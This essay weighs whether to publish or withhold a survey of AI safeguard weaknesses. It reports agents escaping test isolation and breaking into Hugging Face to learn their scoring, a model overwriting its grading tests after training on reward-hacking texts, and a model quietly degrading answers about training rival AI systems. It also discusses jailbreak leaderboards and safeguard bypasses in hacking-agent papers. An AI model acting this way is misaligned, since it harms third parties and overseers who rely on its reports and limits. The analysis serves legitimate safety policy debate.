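Most of an academic survey of safeguards documents their weaknesses. The researcher's argument that four of these weaknesses share a cause could help a developer repair all four at once, and it does not explain how to exploit any of them. Her severity ranking needs more care, especially if she has tested the weaknesses herself. The riskiest part may be the list of open problems that usually ends a survey, which she may think about least. In a survey of safeguards, that list can amount to a list of undefended gaps. If the colleague objects to two paragraphs of it, he or she can discuss them with the researcher without withholding the other thirty pages.

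The danger of a leaderboard depends on how finely it divides the results. FAR.AI ranked four models by the cost of breaking them, which ranged from $58 to more than $14,000. It warns that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the ranking could help him choose which to try. But it covers only four models, and two of them were weak. An attacker choosing at random would need to try fewer than two models on average to find a weak one, so the ranking saves him very little effort.

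Defenders gain more from the ranking than attackers do. A government could refuse to buy systems that fail a minimum standard, or spend its limited testing budget on the weakest ones. Before FAR.AI's comparison, developers had mostly compared each model with their own previous version, which did not show customers whether a competitor's model was safer. The potential harm is severe because the tests covered weapons that could cause mass casualties, but developers can patch the weaknesses. On balance, the published ranking seems to document weaknesses more than it helps anyone exploit them.

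A more detailed leaderboard could fail the test. Combining 67 techniques, four models and five fields gives 1,340 combinations, so a table showing which technique works best for each model and field would save an attacker a great deal of trial and error. MLCommons published much less detail than this and did not reveal which model was weakest against which kind of harm.

A step-by-step guide is designed to make exploitation easier. MLCommons scores AI answers on a scale that also works for documents written by people. An answer gets 0 if it does not help the user do harm, 1 if it gives background or common knowledge, and 2 if it gives specific, reusable information that materially helps. A survey in general terms would usually get a 1, and a working guide would get a 2. MLCommons scores an answer's attitude to the harm separately, so an answer can condemn an act and still get a 2 for its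 instructions. By the same logic, adding warnings to a guide does not make it less useful to an attacker.

### Fifty-four papers on attack software

Software that carries out an attack goes further than a guide, because the user does not have to follow the steps. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviews 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems with little or no human help. Security professionals can use such agents to test a network with its owner's permission, but anyone who obtains one can use it against somebody else's network.

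Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers through a database of academic publications and 19 among later works that cite two early papers in the field. They scored each paper on eleven points, most of them from a 2012 US government report on research ethics and the 2026 rules of six security conferences. The points included whether a paper's authors recognised dual use, released their code and advised defenders. On most points, they marked a paper as explicit, partial or absent. Happe did the coding and discussed difficult cases with Cito. As a check, two AI models coded the papers again, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

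They found that 31 papers (57%) recognised dual use, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. They counted a countermeasure as concrete if the authors had told the responsible company about a weakness, restricted access to their software, or given defenders advice specific to AI attackers. If generic security advice also counts, the share rises to a third. By contrast, 91% of the papers described precautions against accidents during the authors' own experiments.

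In nine papers, researchers deliberately bypassed an AI model's safeguards, and none of the papers mentions reporting this to the model's provider. Providers might first learn of these cases from a survey that collected them, which is another way that finding scattered results can help defenders. Happe and Cito also produced a useful synthesis. Defenders can learn from their counts not to assume that an attacker's AI will refuse harmful orders, while an attacker learns little from them.

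Of the papers in the review, 21 (39%) released their code, and six more (11%) printed their attack prompts without the full code. Four (7%) state that the code was withheld or access to it restricted for security reasons. The other 23 (43%) don't mention whether the code is available.

Happe and Cito found no sign that authors who withhold code take more care in other ways. Among the 27 papers with released code or prompts, 11 (41%) offered at least generic countermeasures, compared with 7 (26%) of the 27 without. In the second group, the only concrete countermeasure was the withholding itself. With so few papers, chance could easily explain the difference. The review also covers only what the papers report, and some authors may have warned providers privately. Happe and Cito co-wrote five of the papers and marked them as their own.

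Of the 27 papers without released code or prompts, 23 give no security reason for it. Their authors may have feared misuse, hoped to sell the software, or never got around to tidying it up, and a reader cannot tell which. Authors can also withhold code and still advise defenders, yet most of the 27 papers contain no such advice.

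## Does withholding a synthesis still work when AI systems can write one?

Withholding code or a survey delays a reader only for as long as they would need to produce the same thing. Suppose our researcher spent four months on her survey, and an AI research tool could write an equally good one from the same two hundred papers in an afternoon. If she shelves hers, as her colleague asks, she delays an attacker by only that afternoon.

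The colleague could reply that the tool may refuse the request, or may make mistakes that a beginner would never notice. He could also argue that readers have good reason to trust a known expert's ranking, and much less to trust one a machine produced on request. The strength of these replies depends on how good the tools are and who uses them.

### How good are AI-written surveys?

Researchers want such tools because they can no longer keep up with their own fields. *SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average number of papers posted online each week in four areas of computer science rose from 580 in early 2023 to 1,377 in early 2026. A survey takes people weeks to months to write and soon goes out of date.

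SurveyWeave divides the work among three AI agents, one each for the collection of papers, the outline and the text. Each agent reviews the others' work, so a problem found during writing can send the system back to find more papers or change the outline. On 36 topics, it scored 6 points higher than the best competing survey-writing system and 8 points higher than Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. SurveyWeave's own team designed the scoring method, and a high score does not show that a reader could safely act on the survey's claims.

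Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *DeepSurvey*. Their system reads each paper in full, compares related papers, and searches the accompanying published code for details the papers leave out. Experts who compared its surveys with ones written by people preferred the AI's work in 83.3% of comparisons for overall quality, and in every comparison for depth.

The team also had an AI model check the citations. The cited sources supported only 63.0% of the claims, and only 56.9% of the citations were relevant. The next best of the five systems scored 50.3% and 42.1%. So the experts preferred surveys from a system that left more than a third of its claims unsupported. They may have been judging how well the surveys read, since checking hundreds of citations takes days.

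Automated scoring has a similar weakness. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a review of AI systems that do scientific work, says the usual measures "reward a document that looks like a survey". It adds that no widely adopted survey generator certifies that its references are free of invented or misattributed sources.

*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) is harsher, describing suspected AI-written surveys as disordered and repetitive, with little of the original structure that a good human author provides. This evidence is partly circular, because a lack of original structure is one reason to suspect that an AI system wrote a survey, so a well-organised AI survey would escape notice. The complaint also predates *DeepSurvey* and *SurveyWeave*, whose designers set out to fix such faults.

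An AI tool could therefore probably find most of the researcher's two hundred papers and sort them into sensible groups. It might or might not notice that four of the weaknesses share a cause. The papers don't show which ten weaknesses still work against a certain product, so somebody would have to run tests to find out. But FAR.AI's toolkit found a working attack on the weakest model for about $58, which suggests that a machine can do some of the testing too.

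### Refusals

A company that runs a hosted model can make it refuse to help. Anthropic did this on a large scale with its Claude Fable 5 model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company launched the model with filters that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists, but thought misuse could be catastrophic.

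A determined user can take a refused question to another model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. The platform's developers built a mechanism that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. A user can also run an open-weight model on their own computer, without a platform.

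Refusals are also harder to justify for research on AI safeguards than for dangerous biology. Most people who ask for a summary of published papers on safeguards are presumably students, engineers and researchers. A provider that refused all such requests would hinder many defenders and only inconvenience a few attackers, who could read the papers themselves.

### Who can catch the mistakes?

The AI tool's mistakes are a more serious obstacle, at least for some users. Suppose an attacker asks the tool for the five steps in the earlier model, and each step has a 63% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 0.63^5, or about 10%. An expert could spot and correct the wrong steps, but a beginner would not know which ones to doubt.

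The 63% comes from *DeepSurvey*'s citation check and is only an illustration. A claim with a poor citation may still be true, so the real chance of success could be much higher. The calculation still shows why reliability matters more in a procedure than in a list of alternatives, where one correct entry may be enough.

If a researcher has tested the weaknesses and published her methods, a beginner can rely on a ranking with her name on it without understanding how she reached it. An AI-generated ranking doesn't give him that assurance, because it may sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Withholding the researcher's ranking therefore takes more from beginners than from experts, who can check an AI-generated one themselves.

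### A trial with laboratory novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined how much AI systems help people who cannot easily check the answers. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone, without instruction, in up to 39 four-hour sessions during the summer of 2025.

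All 153 participants could use the internet. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to also have access to the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could not use AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). These results show no sign that AI helped, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. They calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

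Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been if more novices had succeeded.

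The models often recommended wrong materials and produced wrong sequences. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have known enough to recognise a bad answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

The trial is good evidence that text alone does not turn beginners into virologists, but it should reassure the researcher less, because it is poor evidence about attacks that people can carry out by typing. Someone who tries out a weakness in an AI safeguard needs no manual skill and finds out within seconds whether it worked. If an AI tool gives him ten suggestions and nine are wrong, he has lost a few minutes, while a novice in a laboratory may lose a week over one mistake.

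### Why stronger claims about uplift can also be true

In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on capabilities and safety tests, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

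This is compatible with the trial's result because the two findings concern different people and different models. Hong's participants were beginners, mostly undergraduates, working alone. A well-resourced attacker can hire scientists who notice when a model is wrong and already have the practical skills the beginners lacked. The trial also used models from mid-2025. In its misuse report, Anthropic describes its models from that year as well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their trial as an estimate of the worst case.

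Hong's trial deserves more confidence than Anthropic's statement. The trial was a public experiment, and the team registered its analysis plan before it knew who had been in which group. Anthropic was judging its own product, although a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate its product's dangers when governments may regulate it.

If both are right, withholding a survey is least effective against the attackers who benefit most from AI. A state laboratory could already write its own survey without AI, and can now do it faster. Withholding may still protect against beginners until AI systems become reliable enough for people who cannot check their output.

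### Restricting the data instead of the survey

If reading and compiling become easy, a secret has to depend on something that reading can't supply. Some biologists have turned this key-item argument into a policy proposal.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposed that governments and funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. More than 100 researchers had earlier endorsed a call to prevent the use of AI for deliberate harm such as bioweapons development. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) mistakenly reported that they had endorsed the framework, which is the work of the paper's twelve authors. Jassi Pannu, one of the twelve, told Axios that she was worried less about chatbots than about models that learn from DNA as chatbots learn from text.

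The proposal assumes that such models can do little with viruses unless they have trained on data about viruses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for this. When developers left all viral proteins and their close relatives out of the training data, the models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed just as good with other proteins. However, anyone who has the missing data can restore much of the lost ability by training a model on them. A single retraining run costs about $50 in computing, according to the paper.

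Leaving dangerous data out of a model therefore achieves little if others can download the data and train the model on them. This is a good reason to control the data themselves. Controlling data also works better than controlling surveys, because data can take a laboratory, skilled staff and a lot of money to produce.

A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), proposes sorting data into five levels. The vast majority of biological data would fall in the lowest level and carry no restrictions. The highest level would contain data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form. At the upper levels, approved scientists would run their programs on a secure computer and take away only results that had passed a check. An independent board would write the rules. Scientists would get decisions by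 a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the most practical objection, that controls could delay the response to an emergency, though its writer otherwise admires the proposal. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January 2020, and vaccine designers at Moderna and BioNTech were using early data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposal allows officials to lift restrictions during an outbreak. But openness would have mattered most in January 2020, when the case for it was hardest to prove because a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

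The rules would also cover only new data. If a model can learn enough from what is already public, the new data are not a key item and restricting them protects very little. Some models already predict, from genetic sequences alone, how well a virus will survive and spread, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if such models turned out to be good enough. They also expect secure computing to be expensive and think the scheme can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

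The mosaic principle creates a further difficulty. EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, warns in a memo on federal biological data (2026) that records that each carry little risk may together reveal how to reconstruct features of a pathogen. A scheme that sorts data one type at a time could miss such a combination. EBRC proposes managed access, in which a custodian gives material to vetted people under agreed terms. A custodian who knows what each person has already received can at least look for dangerous combinations.

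Under the proposal, the researcher would leave her survey's categories and explanations unrestricted and protect any results that somebody would have to pay to reproduce. The obvious candidates are her tests of which weaknesses can still be exploited. They are her own new data, so she can still decide who sees them. An AI tool could rebuild most of the rest of the survey from the two hundred papers.

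### When companies judge requests together

An attacker can ask an AI system for a synthesis piece by piece, so companies that run hosted models have to apply the mosaic principle to their own users. The misuse report shows how Anthropic does this.

In one case, a buyer in Russia used Claude to look up suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic admits that each request seemed mundane. But the requests, combined with briefings in which the buyer described how to get around European trade controls, showed a procurement operation that probably served the Russian government and defence industry.

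Several groups developing weapons split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Another user, in China, spent dozens of sessions collecting public information about foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers, and had Claude turn some of it into a 23-page report for senior officials. The report was a full synthesis, even if every source was public.

Anthropic's investigators looked at who was asking as well as what they asked. In another case, a filter blocked help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the scientists as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute, and that combination led Anthropic to investigate further. The company now thinks filters alone cannot deal with such cases, because the same question may come from someone developing a medicine or a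 weapon. It wants to verify who its users are and keep enough data to notice patterns.

The Army promised similar monitoring of piecemeal requests in *Taylor*. An AI company is better placed to do this monitoring because it has a full record of each account's requests. But it can't see the pattern when a user spreads the requests over many accounts or takes half of them to another company, and some of the users in the report did both.

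Judging requests together can also make innocent people look suspicious. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not claim that the scientists in its biological cases intended any harm. Outsiders cannot easily check its conclusions, because Anthropic has the conversations and has withheld the names of the institutions, countries and pathogens in those cases. Withholding the names may be sensible, but it leaves readers in much the same position as a judge who has only an agency's affidavit.

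This monitoring can work even if the researcher publishes her survey. If someone reads it and then tries one weakness after another against a hosted model, the company can notice the pattern and close his account. The company would have to be careful, because an independent researcher testing the same safeguards would produce a very similar pattern.

### AI systems as readers

AI systems also read surveys, and a survey can change what they can do. Yang and colleagues tested this by asking Codex to improve a method that uses neural networks to solve equations from physics. They gave it eight hours and either no literature or a single survey, written by people, an older AI system, or DeepSurvey.

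With DeepSurvey's survey, Codex reduced the error to about 40% of the best published result. It did not beat that result in any of the other conditions. The team ran each condition only three times and reported the best run, so luck may have played a part. Codex did not have the original papers in any condition, so the test also cannot show how much a survey adds to its sources. Still, if AI agents get more from machine-written surveys than from human-written ones, withholding a human-written survey will not delay them for long.

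Surveys of AI misbehaviour raise another worry, because developers train new models on text from the web. A model that learns from many descriptions of AI systems deceiving people might become more likely to deceive people itself. *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, published by Anthropic researchers in January 2025, tested this idea using reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The researchers trained a model on invented documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. The model became more prone to flattery and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code. Further training, of the kind commercial models usually receive, removed the worst of this behaviour.

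In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from the start on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving badly or well. More text about bad behaviour made the models behave worse. Extra text about good behaviour cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

Both experiments used large numbers of documents written for the purpose, so they are weak evidence about the effect of one thirty-page survey in a training set of trillions of words. Withholding the survey would also leave the two hundred papers available. Developers are better placed to deal with the problem, since they can leave such documents out of training or balance them with others. The researcher can make that easier by clearly labelling her survey as an account of AI misbehaviour. A model that never trained on the survey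 could still use it, as Codex did, if somebody supplied a copy, whether that person wanted to repair a safeguard or break it.

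## What does withholding cost?

If the researcher shelves her survey, she slows down the attacker her colleague worries about, but she also slows down everyone who would have used the survey to make AI systems safer. Their losses are easy to overlook because people do not complain about a survey they have never heard of.

Some weaknesses will stay unfixed if the survey is withheld. Suppose an engineer at another company maintains a product with one of the weaknesses in the survey. He hasn't read the paper describing the weakness, which came out two years ago at a small workshop. He could have found the entry in the survey in a few minutes, but without the survey he may not learn of the weakness until someone attacks the product.

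When the researcher withholds her results, other people will repeat her work, especially her tests of which weaknesses can still be exploited in a certain product. If those tests take 100 working days, as in the earlier example, and five teams of evaluators each have to repeat them, the teams will spend 500 days in total. So the test results, the easiest part of the survey to keep secret, would also take defenders the most work to replace.

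Withholding a survey can also leave its mistakes uncorrected. If the researcher is wrong that four of the weaknesses share a cause, an outside reader might notice. A company that keeps the survey to itself might redesign its training around the error.

Withholding also makes it harder for outsiders to test a company's claims. If a company announces that its product resists every known attack, an evaluator needs to know what those attacks are to check the claim.

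Withholding a synthesis deprives newcomers and regulators of an introduction to the subject. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the kind of synthesis these readers need. It sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, so that governments and philanthropists can see what the companies were neglecting. Of these, 31 were about training AI systems with human feedback and 19 were about interpreting the inner workings of models. Only one was about models deliberately built with flaws for testing, and none was about the safety of multiple AI systems interacting.

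A funder might reasonably spend money on the last two areas, although a zero in this count could mean either that no company did the work or that a company did it and kept the results private. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged this problem and tried to compensate by considering which kinds of research each company had an incentive to do. Those incentives can suggest where unpublished work exists, but not what its results were. No comparable count seems to have appeared since this one, which ends in July 2024.

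### When do defenders lose more than attackers?

Defenders usually lose more than attackers from a missing synthesis, as in the earlier example of the two hundred papers, because an attacker may need only one weakness while defenders have to close them all. How much more depends on what defenders could have done with the synthesis.

Suppose a product has ten weaknesses, any one of which is enough for an attack. Without the survey, the attacker has a 30% chance of knowing about each weakness, and the developer has a 60% chance of having repaired it. If these chances are independent, the probability that the attacker knows about a given weakness and the developer has not repaired it is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. The probability that the attacker can use at least one weakness is then 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%.

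Now suppose that the researcher publishes, and the attacker learns about all ten. The result depends on how many the developer repairs:

| Situation | Attacker knows each weakness | Each weakness is still open | Attacker has at least one he can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 30% | 40% | 72% |
| Survey published, developer repairs nearly everything | 100% | 5% | 40% |
| Survey published, developer repairs somewhat more than before | 100% | 20% | 89% |
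| Survey published, developer repairs nothing more | 100% | 40% | 99% |

In the second row, publication makes the product safer even though the attacker learns everything from it. Publication helps if the chance that a weakness stays open afterwards is below 12%, which was the chance before publication that it was both open and known to the attacker. In this example, the developer would have to raise its repair rate from 60% to more than 88%.

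That is a demanding condition, and the probabilities are invented. But if the attacker already knew about all ten weaknesses, publication could not help him, and any extra repair would be a gain. The colleague's case is therefore strongest when attackers know few of the weaknesses and developers would repair few of them after publication.

The developer might repair few of the weaknesses, either because nobody knows how to fix them or because the model is open-weight and people have already downloaded it. Even if the developer eventually repairs 95% of them, the attacker has a 99% chance of having a usable one on the day of publication. Years of better protection may justify a few dangerous weeks, but not if a few weeks are enough for a catastrophe.

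Defenders also gain little from publication if they already have the information. If the survey covers only one company's product and that company's own staff wrote it, the company can make its repairs without publishing. Withholding then disadvantages customers and outside evaluators, who cannot check the repairs, and other developers with similar products.

The asymmetry reverses when an attack requires a chain of steps. In the earlier five-step model, a reader had a 3.1% chance of finding all five steps without help. A defender who searches equally well has a 96.9% chance of finding at least one. If blocking that step stops the attack, the defender rarely needs the survey, while the attacker nearly always does. But a defender may know about a step without realising that it belongs to an attack, and may not be able to block it.

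### What the Hugging Face breach taught other people

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. The order of events suggests that the disclosure may have helped OpenAI identify its agents as the likely source, though OpenAI might have done so anyway.

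In late August OpenAI published its report alongside an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. It judged that their main aim seemed to be working out how their test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

Other companies can use these findings without learning how to break into anything. A company that runs many agents at once can check whether its own agents are isolated, and test designers can check whether their scoring has similar effects. If OpenAI had kept the investigation private, those companies might have learned the same lessons only from breaches of their own.

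The published account was not entirely independent of OpenAI. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control instead of safety"), citing Reuters, says OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public data. The researchers said the main conclusions had survived. That is somewhat reassuring, but readers cannot compare the versions.

The same breach shows how restrictions can harm the people they are meant to protect. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with AI tools from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but the tools' safeguards blocked it. Hugging Face instead turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

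Someone who investigates an attack has to show the AI system what the attacker did, so a filter can misclassify the investigator as an attacker. The victim in this case found another tool, and Information Age does not report how much time the victim lost. But attackers can download open-weight models too, so the filters may have delayed the victim without denying attackers anything.

Withholding a survey raises the same difficulty as blocking a request, because the author cannot see which of her potential readers are defending something. Neither a criminal nor an engineer who urgently needs the survey can read it, unless the author finds a way to send it to the engineer privately.

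### How often does anyone check?

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, but it does not ensure that they look for them. The most direct evidence is Navaie's pilot study, mentioned earlier, in which none of ten alignment papers cited independent verification.

The 95% interval for this result runs from 0 to 27.8%. For zero successes in *n* papers, the standard formula for the upper limit reduces to 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), which is 3.84 / 13.84 for ten papers. If the planned study of at least 30 papers also found none, the limit would fall to about 11%. So the pilot is compatible with more than a quarter of alignment papers citing an independent check, but not with most doing so.

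The pilot has other limitations. Navaie coded all ten papers himself, while the full study will use two coders. Four of the papers were about training with human feedback and only one was about robustness, so the pilot provides very little evidence about any particular area. It also measured only what the papers cited, and a new paper may have no independent check to cite, even if several follow within a year, because other researchers can seldom replicate a result before they have read it.

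In the pilot, nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth. These discussions are useful to readers, but authors cannot list mistakes they have not noticed.

If the low figure holds up, it weakens one argument for publishing the survey, because the researcher cannot assume that anyone will check her work. But it strengthens another, because a survey whose author has retested published results does some of the checking that the field lacks. Withholding it leaves readers with two hundred papers and no easy way to tell which are reliable.

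Readers also need access to the underlying material to check a result. Delaney and colleagues corrected an early version of their count because a fault in their code had left out some relevant papers. They posted the code and their list of papers, so readers can check the corrected figures. If a company made the same mistake in a private survey, people outside the company could not find it or know to look for it.

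### The red-teaming report that NIST did not publish

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, looking for ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. They found 139 new ones. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes the exercise as part of a programme run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST did not publish the report on the exercise.

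*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence chose the red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers among 457 participants in an online round. In two teams, the red-teamers tried to make AI products submitted by four companies misbehave in six categories of risk. They also judged whether NIST's framework for generative AI was useful for guiding this kind of testing.

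NIST's role is a little less clear than The Decoder's account suggests. Kennedy and colleagues treat the online round as part of NIST's programme, but they describe the conference exercise separately and call its government partner "undisclosed". In a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, a participant mentions talking to people from NIST and other parts of government at the event, but this does not establish who ran it.

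Representatives of the companies were in Arlington, so their engineers could probably start on repairs without the report. Other developers did not learn what had been found. The Decoder reports, for example, that Meta's open-weight Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups when people asked in certain languages. Developers of any other multilingual model would have had good reason to test for the same failure. Businesses running their own copies of Llama also needed to know, because Meta could not repair those copies.

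The blogger, who has a doctorate in the humanities, also concluded from the exercise that developers now have to worry about attackers who can get past safeguards with ordinary language, and the public heard about this from a personal blog.

According to The Decoder, people familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. In *unofficial publication* (2025), the blogger confirms that the report never came out, notes the timing, January 2025, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

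The political explanation is plausible, but it rests on anonymous sources and suggestive timing, and other explanations are possible. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been very difficult even under President Biden. One participant suspected resistance to diversity-related topics. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in preventing AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

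### Could an outsider recognise a safety reason?

If an official had said that the report was too dangerous to publish, an outsider could not have read it to check that claim, but could still have asked whether the decision followed from that reason.

Safety concerns justify withholding only dangerous material. That might well include detailed descriptions of the 139 methods, especially those that worked on Llama. But the participants also concluded that some categories in NIST's framework were too vague to be useful. That conclusion would have helped the framework's users and seems hard for an attacker to exploit, so an official worried only about misuse could have released it.

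A safety reason for withholding one study should also apply equally to similar work. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reported on NIST's related pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. NIST published that report in November 2025, during the Trump administration, so it had not stopped publishing red-teaming results altogether.

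The comparison is imperfect because the pilot used harmless tasks. In one, red-teamers tried to make an application reveal television spoilers, which stood in for private or dangerous information. NIST (2025) could print the red-teamers' instructions and the results without helping anyone do harm. A cautious official might therefore have released the pilot report and withheld the conference report for safety reasons.

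CAISI, NIST's AI centre, has since published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, about a contest in which people developed new attacks on AI models and their defences. This makes it harder to argue that nobody could safely publish general lessons from such a contest.

A promise to review the decision later is another way to tell whether an official is withholding a report for safety or to avoid embarrassment. If the danger comes from unfixed weaknesses, the case for secrecy should weaken as companies fix them, so an official with a safety reason could promise to look at the report again in six months. An official who feared embarrassment would have little reason to make that promise, and the report might still be embarrassing after every weakness was fixed.

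On this evidence, safety alone poorly explains why the whole conference report was withheld. An outsider could not tell whether the cause was political caution or bureaucratic delay, because both would keep harmless pages unpublished. An official could also make a political motive look like a safety concern by releasing the harmless parts, warning the companies and describing everything else as dangerous.

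### Commercial reasons for silence

Companies, unlike NIST, have a competitive motive to withhold safety research. Suppose a company discovers a technique that makes AI systems less likely to cause a disaster. Everyone would be safer if its competitors also used the technique, but the company would lose its advantage by sharing it, and most of the benefit would go to people who are not its customers. The company may therefore publish less safety research than would be best for everyone, even if its researchers sincerely want to help.

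The temptation to withhold is greater when the technique also makes a product more useful, as training with human feedback did. A survey of weaknesses creates a different motive to withhold, because publishing it may lead to bad headlines or new regulation. A manager who wants to avoid both can call the survey an information hazard, and may sincerely believe that it is one.

This argument has limits. Publishing safety research can help a company attract good staff and customers, and a disaster caused by one AI company would probably hurt the others. Delaney and colleagues note that some research stays unpublished because writing a paper takes time, as well as because of competition and national security. They also accept that some work on resisting attacks is safer unpublished. The 80 papers they counted show that companies do share safety research, but nobody outside the companies knows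 how many papers could have been published.

There is better evidence that companies have become more reluctant to publish AI research in general. In 2023, FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* relayed a report that Google would publish papers only after it had a chance to use their findings in its products. Ilya Sutskever, then a leading figure at OpenAI, favored sharing less for safety reasons, because he thought it unwise to open up the research behind a technology that might become extremely powerful.

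In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made its scientists go through stricter reviews and more bureaucracy before publishing. According to t3n's *Weniger Transparenz bei Deepmind* ("Less transparency at DeepMind"), the aim was to gain a strategic advantage over competitors. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian company Iris.ai, warned that the restrictions could slow technological progress. These reports show that a company can restrict publication for reasons unrelated to misuse, but they concern AI research as a whole and do not show that DeepMind has withheld a particular safety finding.

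The most recent disputes are about outside evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the discussions and had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

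Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

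A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not share everything publicly because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

Both reasons may be sincere, but they can apply to the same page. An account of how a company trained a model may help a competitor copy it and also help an evaluator work out why the model misbehaves. One of Reuters' sources said that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Readers of a public report usually cannot tell for which reason the company removed a paragraph, unless the company says so or an outside reviewer has seen the original.

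Some companies have promised to make redactions easier to judge. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta says it will explain its redactions where it can do so without creating undue risk. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and the other six a D+ or lower. These grades cover matters such as incident reports and instructions given to models, so they do not measure how much safety research each company withholds.

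Outsiders sometimes discover a restriction that a company has not announced. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, researchers noticed that it refused or gave worse answers to some requests about building AI systems, including requests for help training competing models. Anthropic had not mentioned this limit in the model's documentation. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the company apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it in place. The researchers could find it because they were using the product and could compare its answers. They could not have discovered a survey on a company's internal server this way.

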